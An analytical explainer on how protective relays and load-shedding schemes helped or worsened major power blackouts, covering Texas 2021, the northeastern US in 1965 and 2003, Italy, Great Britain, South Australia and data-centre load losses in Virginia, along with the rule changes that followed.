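The relays might also have been too slow. FERC and NERC report that the grid's inertia ranged from 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds during the storm. If all 17,000 MW had tripped at once, the frequency would have fallen at about 1.5 to 2 Hz per second, passing from the first load-shedding threshold at 59.3 Hz to the last at 58.5 Hz in roughly half a second. ERCOT's rules allow a load-shedding relay to take that long to trip, and its circuit breaker needs more time to open. In practice the generators would not all have tripped at the same moment, but each one that tripped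 would have reduced the grid's inertia, making the frequency fall faster.

A few generators went offline in less than nine minutes. King and colleagues attribute up to 1,800 MW of outages at about 2 a.m., mostly at coal plants, to the abnormal frequency.

### Could the relays have saved the grid without the operators?

If operators had ordered nothing, the frequency would have reached 59.3 Hz. The first step of automatic load shedding would have cut about 3,200 MW, close to the 3,500 MW that operators ordered at 1:55, and this might have stopped the fall. But it would also have had to lift the frequency back above 59.4 Hz to stop the generators' nine-minute timers. If the frequency had settled between 58.9 and 59.4 Hz, the second step would not have operated, and the timers would have kept running.

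The shortage was also still growing. All three relay steps together could have shed about 16,000 MW at that hour's load, and by the evening ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of manual load shedding. Relays could have given operators more time, but operators would still have had to shed more load themselves.

FERC and NERC warn that the relays might have made things worse. If a large generator had failed while reserves were low, the relays' first step would have cut 5% of load on top of whatever operators had already disconnected. This could have caused overvoltage in some areas or pushed the frequency well above 60 Hz, and either could have tripped more generators. FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread. The warning about voltage is plausible, since load shedding contributed to overvoltage in Iberia in July 2021.

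In *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, ERCOT's chief executive, Magness (2021), told Congress it was "not clear" that the automatic system would have prevented further collapse. Magness had an interest in defending the operators' decisions, but the rough figures above also support his doubt. Cutting load almost certainly saved the grid. It is less certain that operators had to be the ones to cut it, because the relays might have held the frequency for a while if the operators had been slower.

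### Competition for the same circuits

Manual and automatic load shedding can disconnect the same customers. At least 25% of load in Texas had to be on circuits with automatic load-shedding relays, and utilities were supposed to leave those circuits alone when they cut load manually. They also had to spare hospitals and other critical customers. As the orders to cut load grew to 20,000 MW, some utilities ran out of other circuits to disconnect. King and colleagues report that utilities manually disconnected over 1,000 circuits equipped with these relays, and possibly more than 2,000.

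Many utilities had more load on circuits with underfrequency relays than they needed, so operators could disconnect some of them without using up the grid's last defence. According to NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* (2022), several utilities reported that up to 60% of their remaining load was on circuits with relays, because they had been disconnecting customers on other circuits. Suppose a utility serves 1,000 MW, of which 400 MW is on circuits with relays. If it cuts 300 MW from its other circuits, the share with relays rises from 40% to 57%.

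Having relays on too much of the load is also dangerous. If 60% of the load has relays and the excess is spread evenly over the steps, a first step designed to cut 5% would cut 12%, which could push the frequency too high. NERC therefore concluded that using some of these circuits for manual load shedding reduced the risk of an overshoot, as long as enough remained for the relays. Using them also let utilities spread the outages among more customers.

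Sharing the outages among customers mattered a great deal. Utilities normally rotate manual load shedding so that each group of customers loses power only briefly. S&P Global (2021) reported that Texas had rotating outages for 7.5 hours in 2011, but that manual load shedding lasted 70.5 hours in 2021 and some customers stayed without power for days. FERC and NERC count at least 210 deaths during the storm, most of them connected to power outages, from causes that included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Some of the outages came from lines that the weather had brought down, so the death count does not reflect load shedding alone.

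### Cutting power to the gas supply

Manual load shedding also cut power to some of the wells and processing plants that supplied gas to power stations. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed were not on utilities' lists of critical facilities. Owners were responsible for applying for that status. King and colleagues cite testimony that Oncor began the storm with 35 gas facilities on its protected list and added 168 more before it ended.

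King and colleagues identified 67 sites in the fuel supply chain for generators, including gas facilities, that were enrolled in an ERCOT programme paying customers to reduce their demand in an emergency.

Load shedding therefore removed some of the supply it was meant to protect. The amount is unknown, because the weather was also cutting power to gas facilities. Load shedding did not start the gas shortage, since suppliers had begun curtailing deliveries to power stations days before the first load-shedding order. Faster switching by relays or operators would not have corrected the fault, which lay in the lists of protected customers.

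### What ERCOT has changed

Texas dealt with the competition for circuits first. By March 2022, ERCOT's rules allowed utilities to manually disconnect circuits that had automatic load-shedding relays, as long as they still met their automatic load-shedding obligation. The current rules also permit exceptions to the 25% minimum when utilities need the load to carry out ERCOT's orders.

The gap in the settings has taken longer to close. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2022) cites the events of 15 February as the reason for the main remedy, a set of three slow load-shedding stages at 59.5 Hz. Each stage cuts 1.5% of load, and the last acts after 150 seconds, well before a nine-minute generator timer runs out.

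On 15 February the frequency fell below 59.5 Hz at about 1:50. These stages could therefore have cut nearly 2,800 MW by about 1:53, before the frequency reached its lowest point. They would not have kept it above 59.4 Hz, but they would probably have shortened the time it spent below that level. Oncor objected to the original proposal because the extra cuts could have further destabilized generators that were already fragile.

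The Texas utility regulator approved the slow stages in January 2023, and they were to become mandatory no earlier than October 2024. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) moved that date to 1 October 2026. It gives the same date for a second change, which divides automatic load shedding into five steps of 5% and requires each relay to wait at least 0.1 seconds.

*Section 2* of the August 2026 edition of ERCOT's operating guide still treated the slow stages as optional and did not yet require additional load at the two newest set points for the ordinary steps, 59.1 and 58.7 Hz. Both requirements were to take effect once ERCOT's systems were ready, but no earlier than 1 October.

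ERCOT has only partly closed the generator side of the gap. It now requires wind, solar and battery plants on the transmission network to stay connected indefinitely at frequencies down to 58.8 Hz, below the first three load-shedding set points. Existing plants had until the end of 2025 to comply, though some could apply for exemptions. The August 2026 edition of the rules kept the nine-minute limit below 59.4 Hz for conventional power stations, so Texas still depends on cutting enough load to raise the frequency before that time runs out.

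## How did line relays spread the North American blackouts of 1965 and 2003?

Relays that protect generators nearly blacked out Texas in 2021. In the northeastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003, relays that protect transmission lines did much to spread the outages. They opened lines that had no short circuit on them, and some of those lines could have carried their load for many more minutes. The relays were working as engineers had set them, but the quantity they measured can look the same under heavy load as it does during a distant short circuit.

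### How a distance relay works

The most common protection for a transmission line is the distance relay, also called an impedance relay. It measures voltage and current at one end of the line and divides the voltage by the current to get an impedance in ohms. A short circuit draws a large current and pulls the voltage down, so the measured impedance drops sharply. Each kilometre of line adds a known impedance, so the measurement also indicates roughly how far away the short circuit is.

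The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes three zones in each relay. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and waits briefly so that a closer relay can act first. Zone 3 reaches well into the lines beyond it and waits one to two seconds. It is a backup that cuts off the fault from further back if a circuit breaker on the next line fails to open.

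To detect a distant fault, zone 3 has to trip at a fairly high ratio of voltage to current, and a heavily loaded line can produce the same ratio without a fault. On a 345 kV line, for example, the voltage between each conductor and earth is about 200 kV. If zone 3 reaches 90 ohms, a current of about 2,200 amperes at that voltage is enough to bring the ratio down to 90 ohms.

| Condition | Voltage | Current | Ratio | Zone 3 |
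|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200 kV | 1,000 A | 200 ohms | no trip |
| Heavy load | 200 kV | 2,000 A | 100 ohms | no trip |
| Same power, voltage 10% lower | 180 kV | 2,222 A | 81 ohms | trips after its delay |

In the last row, customers draw the same power as before, so the current rises as the voltage falls. Both changes lower the ratio of voltage to current, so a 10% drop in voltage reduces it by 19%. Once the relay opens the line, neighbouring lines take over its power, and their ratios also drop towards the tripping point.

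Real relays also measure how far the current lags behind the voltage. The lag is large in a short circuit and small under ordinary load. The relay's reach is shorter when the lag is small, which makes ordinary load less likely to trip it. But the lag is larger than usual on a line that feeds an area short of reactive power, so the load on that line looks more like a fault.

### 1965: a relay setting near Niagara Falls

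Five 230 kV lines carried power north to the Toronto area from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River. In 1956 a breaker failed to open during a fault on one of these lines, and the plant lost all its generation. Ontario Hydro, which ran the plant, reviewed its backup protection and in January 1963 changed the backup relays to also detect faults beyond the next switching point. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US regulator that investigated the blackout, found that this change set the relays at about 375 MW, well below what each line could carry.

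The 375 MW relay setting caused no trouble in 1963, because the lines carried much less than that. By November 1965, outages at a new steam plant had increased Ontario's imports, and winter demand was rising. Ontario Hydro's operating staff did not know about the setting. On 9 November the flow on one line averaged 356 MW, and at 5:16:11 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised it to the setting and the relay opened the line. The five lines had carried a total of about 1,500 MW, so the other four now had to carry an average of about 375 MW each. All four tripped within 2.7 seconds.

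The 1,500 MW then flowed south into New York and overloaded the lines there, and within four seconds the network had split into separate areas. The blackout eventually cut off more than 20,000 MW of load and affected 30 million people. The relay made things worse, since there was no fault to clear and its line was not overloaded.

New York City and much of New England kept their supply for several more minutes. Their generators had about 1,650 MW of spare capacity to meet a shortage of about 1,100 MW, but most of that capacity was in steam plants that could not raise their output quickly enough. The operator at Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, had full authority to shed load but no instructions about when to do so, and made no clear decision in time. The Federal Power Commission thought that prompt load shedding might well have prevented the city's blackout, but left open whether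 relays or operators should do it. Utilities in the Northeast adopted both automatic load shedding and plans to shed load manually within ten minutes.

### 14 August 2003: from Sammis-Star to the break-up

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio. From 15:05, three 345 kV lines owned by the utility FirstEnergy tripped after touching trees. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realize how weak their network had become. The power moved to smaller lines, which failed in turn. One 138 kV line carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes until it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Two seconds later, a zone 3 relay opened the 345 kV line from Sammis to Star.

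Sammis-Star had no fault on it. It was carrying about 120% of its rating, and the voltage at Star was about 91% of normal, which gives a ratio of roughly 69 ohms. The Task Force found that the relay could not distinguish this load from a distant short circuit and had operated as designed. The main trips that followed were:

| Time | Line | Reason for the trip | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Zone 3 | Cuts the 345 kV path from south-east Ohio into northern Ohio |
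| 16:08:59 | Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum | Ground fault, then zone 3 after the line reclosed | Weakens the path from southern Ohio |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima-Fostoria Central | Zone 3, at 80% voltage | Flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumps from 200 to 2,300 MW |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:37 | Three lines in southern Michigan | Zone 3, or zone 2 with a similar reach | Cuts routes from the west towards Detroit |
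| 16:10:38.6 | Perry-Ashtabula-Erie West | Zone 3 | Cuts northern Ohio's last 345 kV link to the east |

The Task Force counted thirteen important lines that tripped in this way after Sammis-Star and before the grid became unstable. Some of the relays in Michigan were nominally zone 2, but their owner had set them to reach far beyond the end of the line and to trip without deliberate delay.

For more than four minutes after the Sammis-Star line opened, the grid settled after each trip, until 16:10:38.6. Then, with northern Ohio cut off from the east, as much as 3,700 MW surged from Ontario into Michigan to supply Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland, and generators began to fall out of step. By 16:10:45 relays had separated the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had disconnected, and the blackout affected some 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load.

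The Task Force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 trips greatly widened and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it. It estimated that without these trips, the overloaded lines might have lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes before they sagged into something. That could have given operators between 15 minutes and an hour to recognize the problem and act.

The estimate for the lines is reasonable, because the 138 kV line had just survived a severe overload for that long. It is less certain that operators would have used the time. FirstEnergy lost its third 345 kV line at 15:41 and shed no load in the 24 minutes before Sammis-Star tripped. In 1965, operators in New York also had several minutes but did not shed load in time to prevent the city's blackout.

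### Why automatic load shedding was not enough

Automatic load shedding responds to low frequency, but Ohio's problem was overloaded lines and low voltage. The eastern grid as a whole had enough generation, and its frequency briefly rose by 0.02 Hz when Sammis-Star tripped. Load-shedding relays in Ohio first operated at 16:10:39, almost five minutes after that trip, as the area around Cleveland was losing its last connections.

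The relays then cut about 1,750 MW of load in the Cleveland area within 11 seconds. In the first few seconds, five nearby power plants disconnected because of the low frequency, removing about 2,450 MW of generation. The shortage therefore grew faster than the relays could reduce it.

Across the region, automatic load shedding removed about 25,600 MW, including 10,648 MW in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario. That is more than 1.5 times what relays cut off in western Europe in 2006, when load shedding succeeded. After western Europe split off, its shortage was steady and its generators stayed in step. The Northeast was still breaking apart while its relays shed load, and its power and voltage were swinging violently. The Task Force said that even a perfect match between load and generation would probably not have held under those conditions.

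Consolidated Edison's relays shed more than 40% of the utility's load in New York City and its surroundings. This should have been a very large correction, but generators kept tripping. Rapid voltage changes also caused the relays to remove less load than planners had expected. The Task Force thought that eastern New York might have regained its balance if it had separated more slowly and with more generation running.

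Ontario's relays shed 3,000 MW of load and then another 4,800 MW. But the province was still sending 2,500 MW to Michigan and Ohio, and 2,300 MW of its hydroelectric generation had ended up on New York's side of a split in the grid. Together, these losses equalled the second round of load shedding. Ontario's frequency fell to 56 Hz, and most of the province blacked out. Load shedding did help some areas, including parts of the islands that survived in New England and western New York.

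### Would shedding load earlier have stopped the cascade?

The Task Force modeled what would have happened if operators or automatic relays had cut 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped. The voltage at Star would have risen from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal, and the load on the line would have fallen from 120% to 101% of its rating. These changes would have raised the ratio from about 69 to 86 ohms, moving it away from the relay's reach. The Task Force concluded that cutting this load could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators did not try to shed load manually, and the utility had no relays to shed it automatically when voltage was low.

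There is a good case for earlier manual load shedding, but it is less clear that a typical voltage-triggered scheme would have acted in time. According to the Task Force, such schemes usually act at around 89% to 92% of normal voltage, sometimes higher, after a delay of several seconds. Voltages dropped significantly when the 138 kV line failed, and Sammis-Star tripped only two seconds later, so the scheme would have needed to respond to the smaller voltage drop before that failure.

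The Task Force states that after the Sammis-Star line tripped, load shedding could no longer have averted the cascade. But it also reports modelling in which a voltage-triggered scheme might have shed enough load by 16:09:06 to reduce or eliminate the overloads that spread the cascade. These statements are consistent only if the first refers to what operators could have done with the tools they had.

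A comparison of two days on a real grid also supports the view that shedding a small amount of load early can prevent a much larger loss. On 2 July 1996, two lines and two large generating units tripped in the western United States, and voltage began to collapse around Boise, Idaho. The grid held for 23 seconds, until a zone 3 relay opened a line between Montana and Idaho. It then broke into five islands, and customers lost 11,850 MW. Similar conditions arose the next day, but an operator shed load manually as the voltage around Boise began to fall, and the disturbance spread no further. The two days were not identical, and the operator on 3 July knew what had happened the day before.

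### Did the relays at least protect the equipment?

There are good reasons to let relays disconnect generators during a disturbance. Large generators are usually the most expensive machines on a grid, and a damaged one can take months to repair. The Task Force points out that a generator that disconnects undamaged can help restore the grid. It judged the 2003 restoration generally effective, although some parts of the United States waited four days for power.

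This argument is strong for many of the trips after 16:10:38.6, when swings in voltage and frequency could have damaged machines, but weak for most of the earlier zone 3 trips. The modelling showed that lines into eastern Michigan from the west and north were not overloaded when they tripped. Lines that were overloaded could probably have stayed in service for some minutes. In 1965 the first line to trip was carrying much less than its capacity.

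Backup protection is still necessary, as the stuck breaker at the Beck plant in 1956 showed, but it does not always require a relay with a very long reach. Utilities can instead install equipment at each substation that detects a stuck breaker and opens the breakers around it. By 2003, many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kV and above because heavy load could trip them.

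Line relays also helped confine the 2003 blackout. Two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped on zone 1 during the power surge and helped shield the grid to the south and west. No operator could have opened them in time. These trips were useful because the grid was already unstable, partly from the earlier zone 3 trips, and the lines happened to be in a good place to split it.

### Rules on relay settings under load

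After the blackout, the company that maintained several of the Michigan lines reduced the reach of their zone 2 relays from 88 to 55 ohms. At any given voltage, it now takes 60% more current to trip them.

NERC's board did not approve a general rule until February 2008, and US regulators approved it in March 2010, more than six years after the blackout. The rule, *PRC-023-1*, lets owners choose among thirteen criteria for each line. Under the first criterion, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, using the rating for a loading period of about four hours. Owners must check this at 85% of normal voltage with the current lagging by 30 degrees. The later version, *PRC-023-6*, keeps the same test.

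A calculation suggests that this rule would probably have kept the Sammis-Star relay from tripping in 2003. With FirstEnergy's rating for the line, the first criterion would have limited the relay's reach to about 51 ohms at a lag of 30 degrees, and the line's ratio was about 69 ohms. The margin may have been smaller, because the line was carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day and the relay reaches further when the lag is larger. Neighbouring operators used a lower emergency rating for the line, which would also have narrowed the margin by allowing a reach of about 63 ohms.

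The same arithmetic gives mixed results for two of the later trips. The line from Perry to Erie West was carrying about 130% of its rating, so a relay that met the criterion could have tripped it only if the voltage had been below about 74%. On the East Lima-Fostoria Central line, where the voltage was 80%, such a relay could still have tripped if the line was carrying more than 141% of its rating. The rule would therefore probably have prevented some of the trips, but perhaps not all.

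It is harder to show that such trips have become rarer. The blackouts of 1965, 1996 and 2003 were years or decades apart, so even a long period without another would be weak evidence that the rule works. The same error also helped split the European grid in November 2006.

The rule also covers only steady load. During a power swing, voltage and current can briefly enter a relay's reach even if the grid is about to recover. When FERC approved the load rule in 2010, it also ordered NERC to develop a standard for these swings. FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard* addresses the standard that resulted. Relays still have to separate generators that have fallen out of step, so engineers cannot solve this problem simply by making every relay slower or shortening its reach.

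## Why do generators and large loads disconnect when the grid needs them?

Power stations, wind farms and large customers have their own relays and control software, and a grid operator may not know how their owners have set them. The line relays that spread the 2003 blackout, by contrast, belonged to the companies that ran the grid. In western Europe in 2006, owners' settings disconnected so many wind farms and small plants that relays cut off about three times as many customers as they otherwise would have. Similar settings contributed to blackouts in Italy in 2003 and South Australia in 2016, and since 2024 they have repeatedly disconnected large groups of data centres in Virginia.

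### Why owners choose sensitive settings

Ride-through is the ability of a generator or load to stay connected during a disturbance in voltage or frequency. Staying connected can damage equipment, and the owner pays for that damage, but everyone on the grid benefits. For example, a steam turbine that runs too slowly may damage its blades, while a single 50 MW plant makes almost no difference to a grid with 30,000 MW of load. Each owner therefore has a reason to disconnect early. If hundreds of owners choose similar voltage or frequency limits, their plants disconnect at almost the same time, when the grid is already short of power.

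Small generators on local networks have another reason to disconnect. If a local network loses its connection to the main grid, a wind turbine or solar installation can keep the wires live, which endangers repair crews and can damage equipment when the network reconnects out of step. To prevent this, owners fit loss-of-mains relays that disconnect the generator. Such a relay can't directly detect that a distant breaker has opened, so it relies on indirect signs, either a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave, known as vector shift, or a high rate of change of frequency. A short circuit or the failure of a large power station can produce the same signs while the local network is still connected.

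Data centres have batteries and diesel generators, so they can leave the grid without interrupting their computing. A contributed article in POWER Magazine argues that owners choose cautious limits because switching to a battery costs nothing and losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Developers then copied designs from site to site, which made many data centres disconnect together.

### What a generator trip does to load shedding

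Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 10,000 MW of generators running, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a deficit of 1,000 MW. At 49.0 Hz its relays cut off 1,000 MW of load, which should restore the balance exactly. If 600 MW of generation disconnects at the same moment, the grid is still 600 MW short. What the load shedding achieved depends on why the generation disconnected:

| | Deficit without load shedding | Deficit after load shedding | Benefit of load shedding |
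|---|---|---|---|
| No generation disconnects | 1,000 MW | 0 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 600 MW trips on its own low-frequency setting | 1,600 MW | 600 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 600 MW is on the feeders that the relays open | 1,000 MW | 600 MW | 400 MW |

With 600 MW missing, the frequency keeps falling at about 0.4 Hz per second and reaches a second step at 48.8 Hz half a second later. (This assumes that the lost generators, like solar panels, had no inertia.)

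If the generators tripped on their own settings, the relays must cut 1,600 MW in total to restore the balance, and better generator settings would solve the problem. If the generators were on the disconnected feeders, each megawatt of load cut reduces the shortfall by only 0.4 MW. The relays would have to cut 2,500 MW, assuming that the other feeders have the same mix of load and generation. Better generator settings would not help, because a generator cannot supply the grid through an open breaker, so the utility would have to choose different feeders to disconnect.

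### Italy, 28 September 2003

Italy's 2003 blackout began in Switzerland, where transmission lines near the border flashed over to trees and tripped, according to the *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) by ARERA, the Italian energy regulator. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) puts the first fault at 3:01 a.m. The remaining lines were heavily loaded, and operators did not relieve them enough to stop more from tripping. Italy then fell out of step with the rest of Europe and lost all its imports at once.

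Automatic load shedding briefly held the frequency near 49 Hz. But generators disconnected as well, the frequency fell again, and the Italian grid collapsed about two and a half minutes after the separation.

Berizzi attributes the blackout to automatic load shedding that could not cut enough load, and discusses faults in how the scheme operated. Load shedding did fall short in the end, but the timing suggests that it came close to succeeding. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds and the usual response of load to frequency, an uncovered deficit of 10% would pull the frequency from 49 to 47.5 Hz in three to four seconds, and a 5% deficit would do so in about 10 to 20 seconds. The grid lasted two and a half minutes, so it must have been near balance for much of that time, and the later generator trips probably decided the outcome.

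Some of those trips may have protected machines from damage, but they forced the relays to cut more load. A generator that stays connected for a few more minutes gives operators time to start hydro plants, as they did in western Europe in 2006.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line between Eaton Socon and Wymondley, north of London, at 4:52 p.m. About 500 MW of embedded generation tripped on its loss-of-mains protection, the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW, and the gas-fired plant at Little Barford lost 641 MW. These figures come from *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary of the grid operator's report by the engineering consultancy TNEI.

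Networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th* explains that the lightning strike first tripped embedded generators through their vector-shift relays. The loss of Hornsea and a steam unit at Little Barford then made the frequency fall so fast that rate-of-change relays tripped more embedded generation. Both types of relay are meant to detect when a local network has separated from the grid, which had not happened.

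*GB Power System* (2019) puts the total loss at about 2,100 MW, more than twice the 1,000 MW of fast response the grid operator held. Within 80 seconds of the lightning strike, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, the level that triggers the first stage of load shedding in Great Britain. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021) notes that the load-shedding scheme had not operated for eleven years. The scheme cut off about 1.1 million customers, and the frequency stopped falling.

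The relays disconnected much more load than the grid gained in net relief. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), as quoted in the campaign group Net Zero Watch's *The Role of Distributed Generation in the UK Blackout*, says that local network companies disconnected 892 MW of load but the transmission system saw a net reduction of only 350 MW. About 550 MW of embedded generation must therefore have disconnected at the same time. Other accounts give different totals for the load. *GB Power System* gives 973 MW of load and about 600 MW of generation, which also puts the net relief close to 350 MW.

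This is almost the ratio in the worked example, but it is uncertain which row of the table applies. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the official report by a government committee on energy emergencies, does not establish whether the generators were on the disconnected feeders or tripped through another mechanism. Opening feeders alone had a much smaller effect in Portugal in July 2021, removing 110 MW of generation along with 680 MW of load.

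The loss exceeded the fast response by 1,100 MW, but 350 MW could still be enough to stop the fall because load also drops with frequency. Load usually drops by 1% to 2% for each 1% drop in frequency, so on a grid with 30,000 MW of load, a 2.4% frequency drop reduces demand by 720 to 1,440 MW. That would have closed most or all of the remaining 750 MW gap.

Load shedding was probably a rescue here too, although an inefficient one and a less clear one than those of 2006 and July 2021. By the same arithmetic, if the grid had been 350 MW short and nothing else had tripped, the frequency would have settled between about 48.2 and 48.5 Hz without load shedding. But embedded generators had already tripped twice in 80 seconds, and a lower frequency would probably have tripped more.

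Trains caused some of the worst disruption. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* cites the rail regulator's finding that power converters on two types of train in south-east England tripped when the frequency fell to 49.0 Hz. On some trains the equipment then stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop, and the stranded trains blocked important routes for hours. Even perfect load shedding could not have prevented this, because it starts at 48.8 Hz, after the trains had already shut down. The disturbance also affected a few hospitals, an airport and a water treatment works.

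### South Australia, 28 September 2016

The next two cases involve software that counts voltage dips. Most wind turbines and data centres can ride through the brief dip that a single short circuit causes, but storms and automatic reclosing can cause several dips in a row.

In September 2016, two tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h hit South Australia almost at the same time. They damaged three 275 kV circuits at places 170 km apart, and the faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes, according to the summary of the official findings in South Australian Hansard (2017). All the operating wind farms rode through the first dips, but their control software allowed only a preset number. AEMO, which runs the electricity market and the grid in eastern and southern Australia, did not know about this limit. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO's finding that nine wind farms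 reached the limit and cut their output by 456 MW.

Power from the neighbouring state of Victoria surged in to replace the lost generation. The surge tripped the Heywood interconnector, the main link between the two states. The frequency in South Australia then fell too fast for load shedding to stop it, and the whole state blacked out.

Frequency can collapse very quickly in a small region that relies on imports. If imports supply half of the region's load and the link trips, the deficit equals the entire output of the remaining generators. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency falls at 6.25 Hz per second. It drops from 49 to 48 Hz in 0.16 seconds, which is about as long as a relay and its breaker take to open a single feeder.

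SBS's *SA's blackout* reports AEMO's conclusion that the state could have avoided the blackout if the wind farms had maintained their output. The energy company AGL responded that its wind farms had performed according to their design, the performance standards and their licences, and that all of its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. Both statements can be true, because if a standard requires a turbine to survive one voltage dip but not a series of them, a turbine can comply and still disconnect in a storm.

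Before December 2016, AEMO reported that the owners of several wind farms had already changed their settings so that the turbines would ride through more voltage dips. The speed of this change suggests that the limit at those wind farms was a cautious choice rather than a physical constraint. AEMO could have asked for the change years earlier if it had known about the limit.

### Data centres in northern Virginia

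On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre load in Virginia automatically switched to backup power within 82 seconds, which left the grid with too much generation. Grids need large loads as well as generators to stay connected, because suddenly losing large loads raises both frequency and voltage.

According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts voltage surges to earth, failed on a 230 kV line. Relays disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, since many faults on overhead lines disappear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Voltage in the area dipped six times, for at most 66 milliseconds each time, and fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

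Data centres had three main ways of responding:

- Battery systems took over during a dip and returned the load to the grid when the voltage recovered.
- Systems with a flywheel and a diesel engine took over at once, and staff usually had to reconnect the load by hand.
- Some data centres counted the dips. Typically, three dips within a minute moved the load to backup power until staff reconnected it.

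About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours, although the first three dips lasted only 166 milliseconds in total. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing equipment and the counters. Both worked as designed, but the utility had not planned for losing so much load at once.

The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 107% of normal. Operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage, and no serious harm followed. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW occurred in the same area in February 2025.

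A loss more than twice as large occurred on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Relays again disconnected the fault correctly. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power and the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Wharton manages reliability engineering at PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The slides also include preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility.

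The timing of the dips was almost the same as in 2024:

| Cause of the voltage dip | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First short circuit | 0 s | 0 s |
| Immediate attempt to reconnect | 0.5 s | about 0 s |
| Second attempt, first end of the line | 15.9 s | 16 s |
| Second attempt, other end | 21.3 s | 21 s |
| Third attempt, first end | 76.2 s | 76 s |
| Third attempt, other end | 81.7 s | 81 s |

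The 2026 times come from a log kept in whole seconds. Dominion recorded the first loss, of 2,970 MW, 24 seconds after the first fault. By then there had been four voltage dips, enough to trigger a counter set to three. This fits the 2024 mechanism, but Dominion has not yet reported which settings were responsible.

A second group of data centres, totalling 1,099 MW, then disconnected. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes this to the high voltage that followed the first loss, which would make it a small cascade. The timing is less certain, because Dominion recorded the second loss 67 seconds after the first, but PJM's data show nearly the whole drop in load within the first minute. The last attempt to reconnect the line, ten seconds before the second loss in Dominion's log, may also have contributed.

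High voltage is probably a more immediate danger than high frequency in this region. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost load, as it roughly did in 2024 and 2026, a rise of 0.5 Hz would require a loss of about 20,000 MW. The two largest groups of data centres in northern Virginia have a combined peak of only about 6,400 MW. A much smaller loss could raise the local voltage enough to disconnect generators too. Overvoltage disconnected generators in Spain in April 2025. On a smaller grid, such as the one in Texas, a smaller loss would be enough to raise frequency by 0.5 Hz.

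### Better settings, fewer retries and different feeders

The most direct remedy is a ride-through standard, which sets how low or high voltage and frequency can go, and for how long, before a generator or load may disconnect. The standard has to cover repeated dips to prevent failures like those in South Australia and Virginia, and it has to allow for what the equipment can do. PJM (2025) described plans to exempt some wind, solar and battery projects from parts of *PRC-029-1*, NERC's ride-through standard for such plants. The exemptions would mostly apply to the extremes of the required range, so they may do little harm if few disturbances reach them.

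Utilities can also change their own equipment. In January 2025, NERC advised them to consider sensitive loads when they set up automatic reclosing. If the Virginia line had tried to reconnect only once in 2024, it would have caused two dips, and counters set to three would not have operated. The drawback is that a line stays out of service longer when a temporary fault needs a second attempt to clear. The matching times in the table show that at least one line in the area still had the old reclosing pattern 18 months after this advice.

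Ordinary load-shedding relays disconnect a whole feeder, including its solar panels and any batteries supporting the frequency. Selective load shedding addresses this loss of generation. *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us*, a Cambridge working paper, argues that planners can no longer treat embedded generation as if it simply reduced demand.

A feeder with 10 MW of load and 12 MW of solar output at noon sends 2 MW to the grid, so opening it cuts off all its customers and makes the shortage 2 MW worse. In the evening, with the same load and no solar output, opening it relieves the grid of 10 MW. A fixed list of feeders to disconnect can therefore reduce the shortage at one hour and worsen it at another. A relay that also measures the direction of the power flow can leave the feeder connected while it is exporting.

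If utilities disconnect only feeders that are importing power, they may not have enough of them on a sunny day to shed the share of load that the plan requires, and the same neighbourhoods would lose power each time. Utilities could instead disconnect individual customers and leave their solar panels running, but that requires many more switches. Neither approach stops generators from tripping on their own settings, so Britain needed to correct its loss-of-mains relays either way.

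### Rules for data centres in 2025 and 2026

Wind and solar plants had the same problem earlier. According to PJM Inside Lines, their settings once disconnected them during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. NERC also began with voluntary measures for data centres, issuing an alert in September 2025 that recommended practices for connecting and studying large loads. Replies to the alert showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked sufficient procedures for computing loads, according to NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026).

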